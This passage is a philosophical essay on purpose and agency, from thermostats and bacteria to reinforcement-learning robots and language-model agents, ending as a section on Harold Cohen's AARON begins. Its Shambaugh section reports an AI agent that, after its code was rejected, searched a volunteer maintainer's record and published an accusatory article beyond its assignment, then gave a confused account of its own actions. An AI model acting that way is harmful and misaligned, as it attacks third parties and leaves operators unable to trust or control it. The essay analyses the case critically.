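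Rosenblueth and colleagues find the same principle in people. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses that purpose but not each muscle movement. If her cerebellum is damaged, her hand may swing more and more widely as the glass nears her mouth, much as a badly adjusted machine overshoots its target on one side and then the other.

They do not mention thermostats, but a thermostat fits their definition very well, perhaps even better than the bacterium does, because 20 degrees is a definite final condition and the bacterium has no target concentration of sugar. Its chemistry returns only the signal for tumbling to a fixed level. But they count an amoeba that follows a source as purposeful, so they would presumably have included the bacterium.

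"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" helpfully distinguishes purposeful behaviour from mere usefulness, but its definition does not identify whose purpose the behaviour serves. The paper calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that the goal governs how it moves, but the navy wanted the ship sunk.

In 1953, the philosopher Hans Jonas objected that the cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one. An animal has sense organs and muscles, as a torpedo has sensors and a rudder, but the animal uses them because it has needs. A machine still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to exist at all. In a later essay, which Barandiaran and colleagues quote, Jonas says of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

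The contrast between the thermostat and the bacterium needs more care, because a bacterium can survive without being active. Biologists keep *E. coli* at minus 80 degrees for decades, during which the cells do nothing, and then thaw it. Jonas could reply that a frozen cell is not pursuing anything either. An active cell without food soon starts to break down, whereas a thermostat can run undamaged all winter in a house with a broken boiler.

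It is less clear why having needs should amount to having purposes. Sachs (2023) explains in *Naturalized Teleology* that Jonas based his case for the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside, and not on scientific explanation. We know what it is to need food because we get hungry, and so we can recognise need in other living things. But this recognition is unreliable. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles, and nearly all the viewers described the triangles as chasing, fighting or hiding.

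### Purpose as a good way to predict

Dennett requires less of a system before he attributes goals to it. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour from the physics of its metal strip, or by assuming it works as its designers intended. We can also treat it as something that wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is now too cold. Dennett calls this last method the *intentional stance*, and thinks a system has goals if the method predicts its behaviour well. He accepts that this gives a thermostat a few very simple beliefs and desires. He attributes none to a lectern, because we can predict its behaviour just as well without saying that it wants to stay where it is.

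We can also use the method to correct our first guess about the goal. If someone puts a bag of frozen peas on the thermostat, the boiler will come on and overheat the room. We would have predicted this if we had taken the thermostat's goal to be keeping its strip at 20 degrees, but not if we had taken it to be keeping the room comfortable. Similarly, nourishment is not the goal that best predicts how the bacterium swims. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use as food and ignores others that would nourish it.

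Several goals may fit the same behaviour equally well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis player, who may be trying to win, to win by a certain margin or to win within a certain time. It concludes that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure. Dennett would put it less starkly, because he thinks a pattern that reliably supports predictions is real. He also thinks fewer interpretations will fit a system that has more ways of sensing and affecting the world.

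*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that talk of goals is only a useful heuristic and that AI systems are just mechanistic devices. This cannot be enough to separate them from bacteria, because *E. coli* is hardly less mechanistic than a thermostat. Biologists can describe, reaction by reaction, the chemistry that makes it swim.

A better complaint is that good predictions don't show whether a purpose is assigned. If the owner turns the dial down to 16, we predict that the thermostat will now aim at 16, and we are right again. The prediction doesn't depend on whether anybody benefits from the result.

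### Purpose as keeping oneself going

Another group of philosophers and biologists looks at how a system is organised. Their best-known predecessor is Kant, who compares a watch with an organism in section 65 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). The parts of a watch are there for one another's sake, as the wheels are there to move the hands, but no wheel produces another. A watch does not replace its missing parts, repair itself or make more watches. The parts of an organism are there for one another's sake too, but they also produce and maintain one another. A tree grows leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant therefore calls an organism a *natural purpose*.

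Kant thought that we have to regard organisms as purposive in order to study them, but that this tells us about our own way of understanding, not whether organisms really have purposes. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that we can now go further. They combine Jonas's philosophy with the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. In a cell, enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so that they can keep working. If this is what makes an organism a natural purpose, then whether it is one depends on its chemistry and not on how we look at it.

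Barandiaran and colleagues turn this idea into three conditions that any agent must meet:

- *Individuality.* The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium produces the membrane that separates it from the water. With a thermostat, people decide where it ends. A shop sells the box on the wall, but a heating engineer might count the wiring and the boiler as parts of the same system.
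- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system must be an active source of its dealings with its surroundings, at least some of the time. It need not supply all the energy, since a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. The bacterium meets this condition when it reverses its motors. The thermostat comes closer to meeting this condition than the others, because the bending of its strip determines whether the room gets any heat.
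- *Normativity.* The system must regulate what it does by a norm that it generates itself, so that it can fail by its own standard and not only by ours. A bacterium that finds no food cannot go on producing itself. The thermostat's norm is 20 degrees, and its owner chose it.

They also explain why an agent needs all three conditions. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they do not follow any norm of hers. A kitten needs to stay warm, but when its mother lies down beside it, the mother is the one who acts. The second and third conditions make sense only for something that is already an individual, so strictly speaking the thermostat fails all three.

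Adler's experiments suggest that the bacterium is an imperfect example of a system with its own purposes. In much of what *E. coli* does, its receptors respond to a chemical whether or not the cell can digest it. Barandiaran and colleagues instead choose a bacterium whose metabolism directly affects how it swims. *E. coli* still needs food, so it still has a norm of its own, but that norm is less directly connected to how it swims. It swims towards sugar because earlier cells that did so tended to survive.

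Suppose a thermostat controls the heating in a mountain hut, and its electronics would fail permanently at minus 20 degrees. By keeping the hut warm, it also preserves itself, which gives it a little of what the bacterium has. But a factory made its parts, which do not make or mend one another, and in a milder climate they would last for years without the thermostat doing anything. A bacterium's proteins wear out wherever it lives, so it has to keep replacing them.

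Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Their definition also applies to other networks of processes that sustain one another, such as social habits or patterns of brain activity. It needs to be this wide because many human purposes do nothing to keep anyone alive. An amateur violinist may spend her evenings learning to play the Brahms sonatas well. If she stopped, she would survive but would no longer be a violinist, and the standard she might fail to meet belongs to that part of her life. The wider definition fits her better than one based on survival, but it also makes it harder to say in advance which machines are excluded.

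### A robot that learns to take the lift

A thermostat does not learn, and its makers chose both its goal and the means of reaching it. Many AI systems find the means by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. It learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over time.

Imagine a hospital robot that starts each trip in a corridor. It can hand a leaflet to a visitor, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, or it can take the lift, which earns nothing. From the lift it can go on to the pharmacy and collect some medicine, which earns 10. The program stores a value for each action, its estimate of how much reward will follow. All the values start at 0. After each action the program updates the value by the rule

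new *Q* = *Q* + *α*(*R* + *γQ*′ − *Q*).

Here *Q* is the old value of the action, *R* is the reward it just produced, and *Q*′ is the value of the best action now available. The number *γ* makes later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones, and *α* determines how much each experience changes the estimate. In this example, *γ* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.5.

The program sometimes picks an action at random, so the robot eventually takes the lift. The first time, this earns nothing, and the value of taking the lift stays at 0. The robot then collects the medicine and earns 10, so the value of going from the lift to the pharmacy rises to 5. The next time the robot takes the lift, it still earns nothing, but an action worth 5 is now available. The value of taking the lift becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0), or 2.25. That is more than the leaflet can be worth, so the program now chooses the lift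 except when it picks at random, although taking the lift has never earned a reward.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems which learn in this way are agents, at least in a minimal sense. He contrasts them with AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. After each picture in training, AlexNet received the correct label, and its answers did not affect which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another. The robot takes the lift because of what it can do afterwards. For Butlin, an agent is a system that has learned to produce its outputs because they contribute to later success.

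He also distinguishes goals from functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it has no goals, because only a whole system that interacts with its surroundings over time can have them. A thermostat has no goals either, because it does not learn, but AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself, presumably does have them. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

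Butlin leaves biological cases for later work, but his definition seems to exclude the bacterium, which inherited its way of swimming and does not learn a better one. The definition would therefore count the hospital robot as an agent and *E. coli* as something less, while the organisational account does the reverse. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Butlin is asking whether the system as a whole pursues a goal. He makes a good case that the robot does, but he does not claim that the goal originated with the robot. It came from the hospital, which decided that medicine was worth 10 and a leaflet 1.

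### The case against learned systems

Several critics consider that point decisive. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, with machine-learning systems that stay within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". They conclude that current AI systems lack even basic agency, but do not rule out that future systems might have it without being conscious.

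However, a machine's rigidity is a poor reason to rank the bacterium above it, because *E. coli* is rigid too. It cannot decide to stop seeking sugar, and it runs and tumbles by much the same rule all its life. Formosa and colleagues adopt three criteria of agency, one of which is the ability to change one's behaviour through experience, and the hospital robot does better on that criterion than the bacterium. They also say that the goal-directedness of such systems, seen through Dennett's intentional stance, is "more apparent than real". Dennett would not accept this contrast if attributing goals to the systems predicted their behaviour well.

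Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a better reason. He grants that algorithms can have purposes and a degree of autonomy, and that the "models" a bacterium uses to find food may be simple evolved mechanisms. But he argues that an organism manufactures itself and has the primary goal of continuing to do so, which nobody assigned to it, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from the people who supply its objectives, its data and the computer it runs on. This argument does not depend on how capable the algorithm is.

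*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces by nature, but a bed is for sleeping in because people made it for that. The goal of maximising a reward is external to an AI system in the same way.

But Jaeger conflates two claims: that the robot's goal came from someone else, and that the robot does not produce or maintain itself by pursuing it. Both are usually true of the machines we know, but one can be true without the other. The difference matters because our own goals also came from somewhere.

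### Did evolution assign our purposes too?

Dennett pressed this objection in a 1987 essay. Suppose you want to live to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule. You build a robot to look after the capsule for four hundred years. It will have to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans that you cannot foresee, but all its goals will derive from your goal of surviving. Dennett observes that natural selection shaped us in much the same way, as machines for preserving our genes. If the robot's purposes are borrowed because of their origin, then our purposes are borrowed too.

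Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, use a related argument against the idea that only living things can have motives of their own. A bacterium does only what its state and the forces acting on it determine, so in their view it follows rules just as a program does. If evolution could produce concerns from such beginnings, they see no reason why a program could not develop them too.

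The thermostat's owner wants a warm room, but natural selection does not want offspring or anything else, so it had no purpose to assign. This is a real difference between the thermostat and the bacterium, yet it cannot be what makes our purposes ours. If we discovered that Putnam's superintelligent creators had designed us to enjoy food, our hunger would still be our own.

Some bacteria do have makers with purposes. Since 1982, drug companies have sold human insulin made by *E. coli* into which genetic engineers inserted the human insulin gene. Making insulin is these cells' assigned purpose. It does nothing for the cells and uses up materials they need for growth, so a mutant that stops making it can outgrow the rest. The cells also take in sugar, which keeps them alive. If chemists one day built an entire bacterium from scratch to clean up a sugar spill, its uptake of sugar would be as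 much a product of design as the insulin gene, but the cell would still starve without sugar. The two purposes differ in what each now does for the cell, regardless of who put it there.

Butlin gives history a larger role. He accepts that "swampman", an imaginary exact copy of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first, because it has never learned anything. History helps to explain why a system behaves as it does and what a part of it is for. But a bacterium that formed by chance in the same swamp would need sugar within the hour, like any other bacterium, and it is hard to see why it would need a past before finding sugar could be good for it.

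So a goal's present role seems to matter more than its origin, but a goal can have more than one role. It can guide what a system does, and reaching it can also make a difference to the system. Even a goal that nobody assigned may do only the first. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and other researchers described a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. They had rewarded the program for getting the coin, but when they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. No one had given it the goal of running to the right. If that was anyone's goal, it was the program's, but whether it reached the end made no difference to the program.

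Human goals can also depart from whatever selected them. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and people who use contraception have the desire without wanting the children. But their desires are also connected with many other things they care about, such as love, company and sleep. The warehouse clerk similarly made her manager's order her own purpose because her wages, and perhaps her child's vaccination, depended on it. The hospital robot has only its rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the common assumption that all goals amount to maximising a reward, and here it is fair to ask whether the robot is after the medicine or just the reward of 10. The hospital could add a reward for returning to the charger, and the robot would then learn to keep its battery full. But if it failed, it would only stop in the corridor, and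 all its values would still be intact if a porter plugged it in a year later.

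## Language-model agents with no task: where initiative comes from

The hospital robot had a job, and the hospital had decided what each part of it was worth. A language model, a learned system that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time, has no job until somebody gives it one. Yet programs built on these models now do things that nobody asked them to do at the time. They send messages at seven in the morning and start projects, and at least one has published an attack on a stranger. Anyone who denies that machines have initiative needs to explain where these actions come from.

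### How such an agent runs

A language model does nothing between requests. When it has finished its answer the computation stops, and the numbers that training set stay as they were. To turn a model into a language-model agent, a programmer adds several things around it:

- A *standing instruction* is a text that describes the agent's role and goes at the start of every request.
- *Tools* give the model's output effects. The model asks for a tool, such as a mailbox, by producing text in a fixed format. An ordinary program then does what the text specifies and adds the result to the next request.
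- A *memory file* holds text that the model has asked the program to store. The model's numbers do not change, so it has no other record of earlier days.
- A *loop* calls the model again after each result until it stops asking for tools. Often a *timer* starts the loop afresh at set times.

OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, works this way. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user's account of running it on a small computer, describes it as a collection of instructions, a connector to services such as email, and a timer. The instructions and memories are in seven text files, one of which is named "soul".

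Suppose that Ruth, the secretary of an amateur choir, sets up an agent of this kind in March. Her standing instruction is to help the choir run smoothly and to tell her if anything needs her attention, and the timer goes off every half hour. One Thursday in May, while she is asleep, the following happens:

1. At 7:00 the timer starts the loop. The program sends the model the standing instruction, the memory file, the time and a request to check whether anything needs attention.
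2. The model asks for the calendar. The program fetches it and calls the model again with the day's only entry, a rehearsal at St Anne's Hall at 7:30 in the evening.
3. The model asks for new mail. The caretaker wrote at 6:40 that the boiler has burst and the hall will be shut all day.
4. The model asks for a search of the memory file. It contains a line from March: the school will lend its gym if somebody asks Mr Okafor by noon.
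5. The model produces a message to Ruth, which the program sends: "St Anne's is shut tonight. Shall I ask Mr Okafor for the gym? He needs to know by noon."
6. The model produces a line for the memory file, "Asked Ruth about the gym, no answer yet", and asks for nothing more. The loop ends.

At 7:30 the timer goes off again. Because of the new line in the memory file, the model does not produce a second message. In OpenClaw it would answer with a code word meaning that nothing needs attention, and the program would discard it.

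Nobody asked the model to message Ruth. A timer made it run at 7:00, but it had also run at 6:30 and sent nothing. The difference at 7:00 was the caretaker's email and what the model did with it. Similarly, a night watchman may make his rounds on the hour because his employer requires it, but if he smells smoke at three o'clock and calls the fire brigade, we credit him, rather than the clock, with the call.

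Whether the agent started unprompted depends on what we count as part of it. The model by itself never starts anything. The whole system, including the timer, starts every half hour, but so does a mail program with a built-in clock. Some agents can set their own timers. Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes agent describes a tool that lets the agent create, change and remove scheduled jobs when a user asks it to. If Ruth's agent set itself a reminder to look for Mr Okafor's reply at noon, then the model's output at seven would start the loop at twelve. We could still trace everything back to Ruth, who installed the agent in March, but we can also trace the warehouse clerk's telephone calls back to other people if we go far enough.

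A more informative question is what the agent was trying to achieve and who decided how to achieve it. Ruth wanted the choir to run smoothly but had not thought about burst boilers. The model connected the caretaker's email with a line about a gym from two months earlier. It showed the kind of initiative that managers praise in employees, in service of Ruth's goal.

### Eighteen runs without a task

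Ruth's instruction was vague, but it was still an assignment. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, studied agents without one. He ran six of that summer's strongest models three times each.

Each run consisted of ten *cycles*. In each cycle the model could reason and use its tools, and at the end it wrote a note to itself, which the program gave it at the start of the next cycle. The tools let it store, search and delete memories and write to a human operator, who could reply but not write first. The model could not run any code it produced.

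The instruction described the model as a "task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" that could do what it wanted. It then explained the cycles and the memory. It said that all activity had to originate from the model, which had to "proactively choose what to explore", and ended with "Enjoy!"

Szeider found three patterns. In seven runs the model gave itself a project and worked on it. In four it ran experiments on itself, and in another seven it philosophised about its own nature. The models differed a great deal in which of these they did:

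| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 took up ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with a chemical called a pheromone, and computer scientists have long used an algorithm that imitates this. The model proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It worked out formulas for this, connected the idea with reinforcement learning and wrote a program to test it. Because it could not run the program, in the last cycle it checked the code line by line and found four mistakes.

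At the end of one cycle, Gemini predicted that it would begin the next by writing to the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself. It then explained that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do so.

This explanation is doubtful. The model had just received an instruction that mentioned a database of memories, so it was likely to read them first, and the experiment did not test whether there was any pull. The prediction was also odd, because Gemini treated its own next action as an event to forecast. A woman who tells her husband that she will call her mother first thing tomorrow is normally expressing an intention. If she reads the newspaper instead, she has forgotten or changed her mind, and would not report it as a result about how predictable she is. Gemini, however, had set out to run an experiment and may have had no plan to write to anyone.

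Opus 4.1 began one run with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced. It moved on to Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof, then turned to scientific theories of consciousness after the operator questioned the connection. Near the end it asked the operator how one could win the game they were playing. The operator replied that it was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the model concluded that being finite gives things meaning.

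### What the experiment can and cannot show

Szeider's loop started every cycle, so the experiment cannot show that a model would begin anything unprompted. A model also could not leave a cycle empty, because it produces text whenever a program calls it.

The instruction was also less open than it sounds, because it told the models to explore, choose a subject and be active. A model that replied ten times that it preferred to do nothing would have been disobeying. The models reused some of the instruction's wording in their goals. The o3 run about ants, for example, began with the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", a phrase taken from the instruction. A sentence telling the model that it exists in cycles may also have encouraged it to think about its existence. Szeider did not compare different wordings, so it is hard to know how much each sentence contributed.

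The operator also influenced the agents. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. Opus drew its conclusion from the remark about being mortal.

The most interesting result is how the models differed. All six received the same instruction, so it cannot alone explain why GPT-5 designed things while Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature. If a teacher tells thirty children to write about anything they like and one writes about ants, the teacher started the writing but the child chose the topic. In the same sense, o3 chose its topic. Szeider thinks the patterns come from the models' training text and not from self-awareness. That is very likely, but a child's interest in ants also has a source, and we still say the child chose to write about them.

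Even this result needs some caution, because each model had only three runs. Szeider also set the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, between 0 and 0.2 for every model. A low temperature makes a model more likely to do the same thing each time, so it may explain part of the consistency. It cannot explain all of it, since Grok ran at a temperature of 0 and still produced all three patterns.

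No model asked for more powers, complained about its limits or tried to continue after the end in any of the eighteen runs. We would expect this if nothing was at stake for the models. However, the main instruction did not mention that there would be only ten cycles, so the models may not have known there was an end to object to. Szeider also asked each model to rate, on a ten-point scale, how much experience each of the eighteen histories suggested. Ratings of the same history sometimes ranged from 1 to 9 across models, so an agent's writings about itself seem a poor guide to what it is.

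A better test would give the model an explicit option to stop, use several wordings of the instruction, and check whether the model returned to its project after an interruption. If o3 went back to its ant project after a week of other work, with no reminder except its own notes, the case that it had set itself a goal would be much stronger.

### Agents on the open internet

In 2026 many people left agents running for weeks, with far more tools than Szeider had provided. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a website that the lab's agents apparently helped to build, describes an agent that after a week had an email account, a social media presence, opinions about AI identity and a feud with another agent over which of them coordinated better. The idea was to give an agent a workspace and see what it built. The account is livelier than Szeider's but is worse evidence, because it does not separate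 what people had suggested to the agent from what it did without suggestion.

The same problem affected Moltbook, a social network where OpenClaw agents post messages to one another. Early in 2026 its agents attracted attention by founding religions and complaining about humans. A study from Tsinghua University looked at the timing of the posts. An agent woken only by a timer posts at fairly regular intervals, and a person's prompts make those intervals less regular. The study estimated that people were responsible for 54% of the activity. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* points out that it is unclear whether these people wrote the posts themselves or told their agents what to write. Either way, a post on Moltbook does not prove initiative unless somebody knows what the agent's owner typed.

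### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The Shamblog is the website of Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he became the subject of the best-documented case so far of an agent doing something its operator apparently had not asked for.

Programmers download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's explanation, from his first post, that AI agents had been sending the project many poor contributions. The maintainers therefore required a human who could show an understanding of any new code.

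An account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up part of the library. The proposal answered a request labelled "Good first issue", a label projects use for easy tasks that suit newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed it because the task was meant for human contributors. The account then published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, and linked to it under the closed proposal.

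The account also published a log of its actions, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which claims that the change cut the time for one operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second. After the rejection, the agent looked up Shambaugh's own contributions and found that the project had accepted a change of his that saved only 25%. It used this in the article as evidence of hypocrisy. When its first comment contained a faulty link, it deleted the comment and posted another. The log ends with a list of plans, including watching for Shambaugh's reply and collecting incidents to support "AI contributor rights".

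Several days later the operator came forward anonymously and, in a statement printed on The Shamblog, described the project as a kind of social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, to set its own reminders for nearly everything, and to blog about its work. The agent ran on several models from different companies. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

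The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the denials around them suggest a missing "not". After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* adds that nobody knows why the operator let the agent run for another six days.

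The agent's "soul" file contained its standing instructions. They described the model as a "scientific programming God" and included directions to have strong opinions, call things out, and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it, but also not to be an asshole. None of them mentioned Shambaugh or attacks on critics, but they make an angry reply to a rejection easier to understand.

However, it is uncertain who wrote those lines. The file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. In the part of the statement quoted in a Hacker News thread, the operator guesses that the agent picked up some of this on Moltbook. Other lines contain spelling mistakes that look human.

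### How much the agent decided

No outsider has seen the operator's messages or the models' inputs, so the operator's account could be false. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent.

He has fairly good evidence against the last possibility. In an earlier post, The Shamblog shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the article appeared eight hours into that stretch. A person would have had trouble keeping this up, or researching and writing so much so quickly. But the operator could still have sent one short message telling the agent to hit back, which would hardly have shown up in the timing. On that question we have only the operator's word and some indirect signs.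 For example, the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be strange if somebody had been using it to stir up trouble.

If the operator was telling the truth, the four parts of the activity had different sources. A reminder led the agent to check for comments, and Shambaugh's comment gave it an occasion to act. The operator had set the goal of getting fixes into scientific software. The model determined the means, which included looking into a volunteer's history and accusing him in public. Nothing in the record suggests that the rejection harmed the agent.

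Suppose the warehouse clerk's manager had told her to answer people herself and stop asking him, and she had reacted to an unhelpful haulier by writing to a newspaper about the haulier's character. We would blame the manager for giving her so little supervision, but we would say that she wrote the letter. We can say the same about the agent and its article, because the search through Shambaugh's record and the repaired link were steps towards a result and not just sentences in a familiar style. One objection is that the agent merely continued a text in the way such texts usually go, since the internet is full of angry posts by programmers whose work has been rejected. That may well explain the article's tone, but it does not explain away the search or the repair.

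It is harder to believe that the agent had taken up the cause of AI contributors. A person with a cause comes back to it. In *Evening Ops*, the log for the following night, Rathbun (2026) describes repairs to the documentation of one scientific program and to a file reader in another, followed by a routine check of the account's open proposals. Willison reports that the account apologised and went on submitting code to other projects. So the agent pursued the goal of submitting fixes for days, but its goal of defending AI contributors may hardly have existed outside the text where it announced that goal.

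The agent also gave a poor account of what it had done. In a later comment it rejected the argument that the operator was responsible, but wrote that it could only work within the parameters it had been given. It named its deployer as MJ Rathbun, which was its own name. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, and the comment gives us no reason to trust the agent's explanation of why it attacked him.

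The case is no longer isolated, since developers disclosed several times in 2026 that their agents had acted beyond their assignments.

### Agency without intelligence, or a joint act?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of language models can explain such cases without assuming that the agent understood anything. He argued in a 2023 article that language models can act successfully without being intelligent. A system can write an effective letter without understanding what a letter is. On this view, Rathbun acted without being intelligent.

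In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is far too wide. Floridi and Jeff Sanders had defined an agent as a system that starts a change in its surroundings, affects them or exerts power over them, and they accepted that an earthquake would qualify. Van Lier prefers to reserve the word for beings that have some things "up to" them, which excludes earthquakes because nothing they do is up to them.

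She also denies that language models have separated action from intelligence. ChatGPT writes nothing until somebody prompts it, and it writes little of value unless that person chooses a good prompt and corrects the result, so the person and the system produce the text jointly. She borrows the idea of a *collaborative agent* from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons. In such a collaboration, the machine works under human supervision and authority, and the pair as a whole does not lack intelligence.

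This is a good description of how most people used chatbots in 2023. It fits Ruth's choir less well, because she was asleep when the message went out, though she had written the instruction and would read the result. People who do something together usually know that they are doing it, but Rathbun's operator learned of the article only after it was public. The operator had authority over the agent but apparently did not supervise it.

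The idea of a joint act becomes too broad if it includes everyone whose work made the article possible, such as the operator, the companies that trained the models and the programmers whose angry posts were in the training data. By that standard, nearly everything a person writes would be a joint act with her teachers.

Van Lier leaves open whether language models are agents in her stricter sense. She suggests that an agent follows stable patterns but can always depart from them, and asks whether a model can settle anything without a prompt or choose not to respond. The timer does not fully resolve either question. The model in Ruth's agent can decide that no message is necessary and so not respond to the caretaker, but it cannot decline to run at half past seven.

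### Who sets the goals

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, think it is a mistake to look for a single point at which agency begins. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a paper they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and its possible actions;
- having or acquiring goals and using its resources to reach them;
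- estimating how much each possible action is worth;
- choosing and starting an action on that basis;
- planning a sequence of actions and keeping track of it;
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened;
- doing all this more or less without outside control.

Together these make up a system's profile. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks for dust has a similarly low profile. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either an agent.

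Ruth's agent would do well on representation and planning. It would do less well on learning, because only its memory file changes. It also does a great deal without outside control, but that capacity concerns how a system works towards its goals. A system could have it in full while serving only its owner's goals.

Chai and Railton acknowledge that, for now, people mostly specify the goals of AI systems, which are free only to form plans and intermediate goals. Human beings and other animals also change their final goals. Chai and Railton think this is useful because fixed responses, though they need less thought, leave an agent less able to adapt when circumstances change. They do not regard having a goal set from outside as part of agency, so their account does not rule out a machine changing its final goals too.

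The companies that build the most capable agents draw the line in much the same place, at least in what they publish. Agents can show initiative within a task, but the company decides what the research is for. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI also wrote that "people still set our research priorities".

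In a post of the same month about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work. Anthropic was measuring its own product and, as it acknowledges, used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't show who chose the questions. A junior researcher can lead a project from the first experiment to the final report after somebody else has decided that it is worth doing. To judge whether Claude is taking over that decision too, readers would need Anthropic to report how often Claude proposes projects and how often people reject them.

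### An automaton that one can talk to

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros test language models against Barandiaran's three conditions for agency, which separated the bacterium from the thermostat. They conclude that ChatGPT is not an agent. It is not an individual in their sense, because its activity does not produce it and hardly affects it. It also does not generate its own norms. They think it partly fails the remaining condition, because it is not the lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. They prefer to call it an interlocutor, or a library that talks.

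A timer and tools strengthen its case on the last point, since Rathbun kept dealing with dozens of strangers for days. The soul file might seem to help with the norms. If the agent did write "Don't stand down" into its instructions, it set a standard for its later behaviour, much as people do when they make a resolution, and it would have fallen short of that standard by giving way to Shambaugh.

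But the agent did not have to do anything to keep that standard, whereas the amateur violinist has to keep playing to remain a violinist. The line in the file would have stayed the same even if the agent had given way to everyone or had never run again. Any new session would have read it just as it would a line written by the operator. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but anybody with a copy of its files could start it again on a different model.

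Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models may change human agency more than they add a new kind of agency. A hammer or a calculator helps a person do what she already intends, but a language model can take part while she is still forming the intention. They call the result "midtended" agency. Suppose the woman with the birthday greeting types "Do you remember" and her mail program suggests "the summer we built the raft?" She would not have remembered the raft without the program, but she accepts the suggestion, adds a line about how the raft sank, and means every word by the time she schedules the message.

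## Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON: does creating require an agent?

AARON, a program that the British painter Harold Cohen (1928–2016) developed for about forty years, made thousands of original drawings without help. But it could not tell a good drawing from a bad one, so it could not reject the bad ones. Cohen doubted that making original drawings in this way was enough for creativity. Some philosophers go further and hold that only an agent can be creative. On this view, a program must be a subject before it can create anything.

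### How AARON drew

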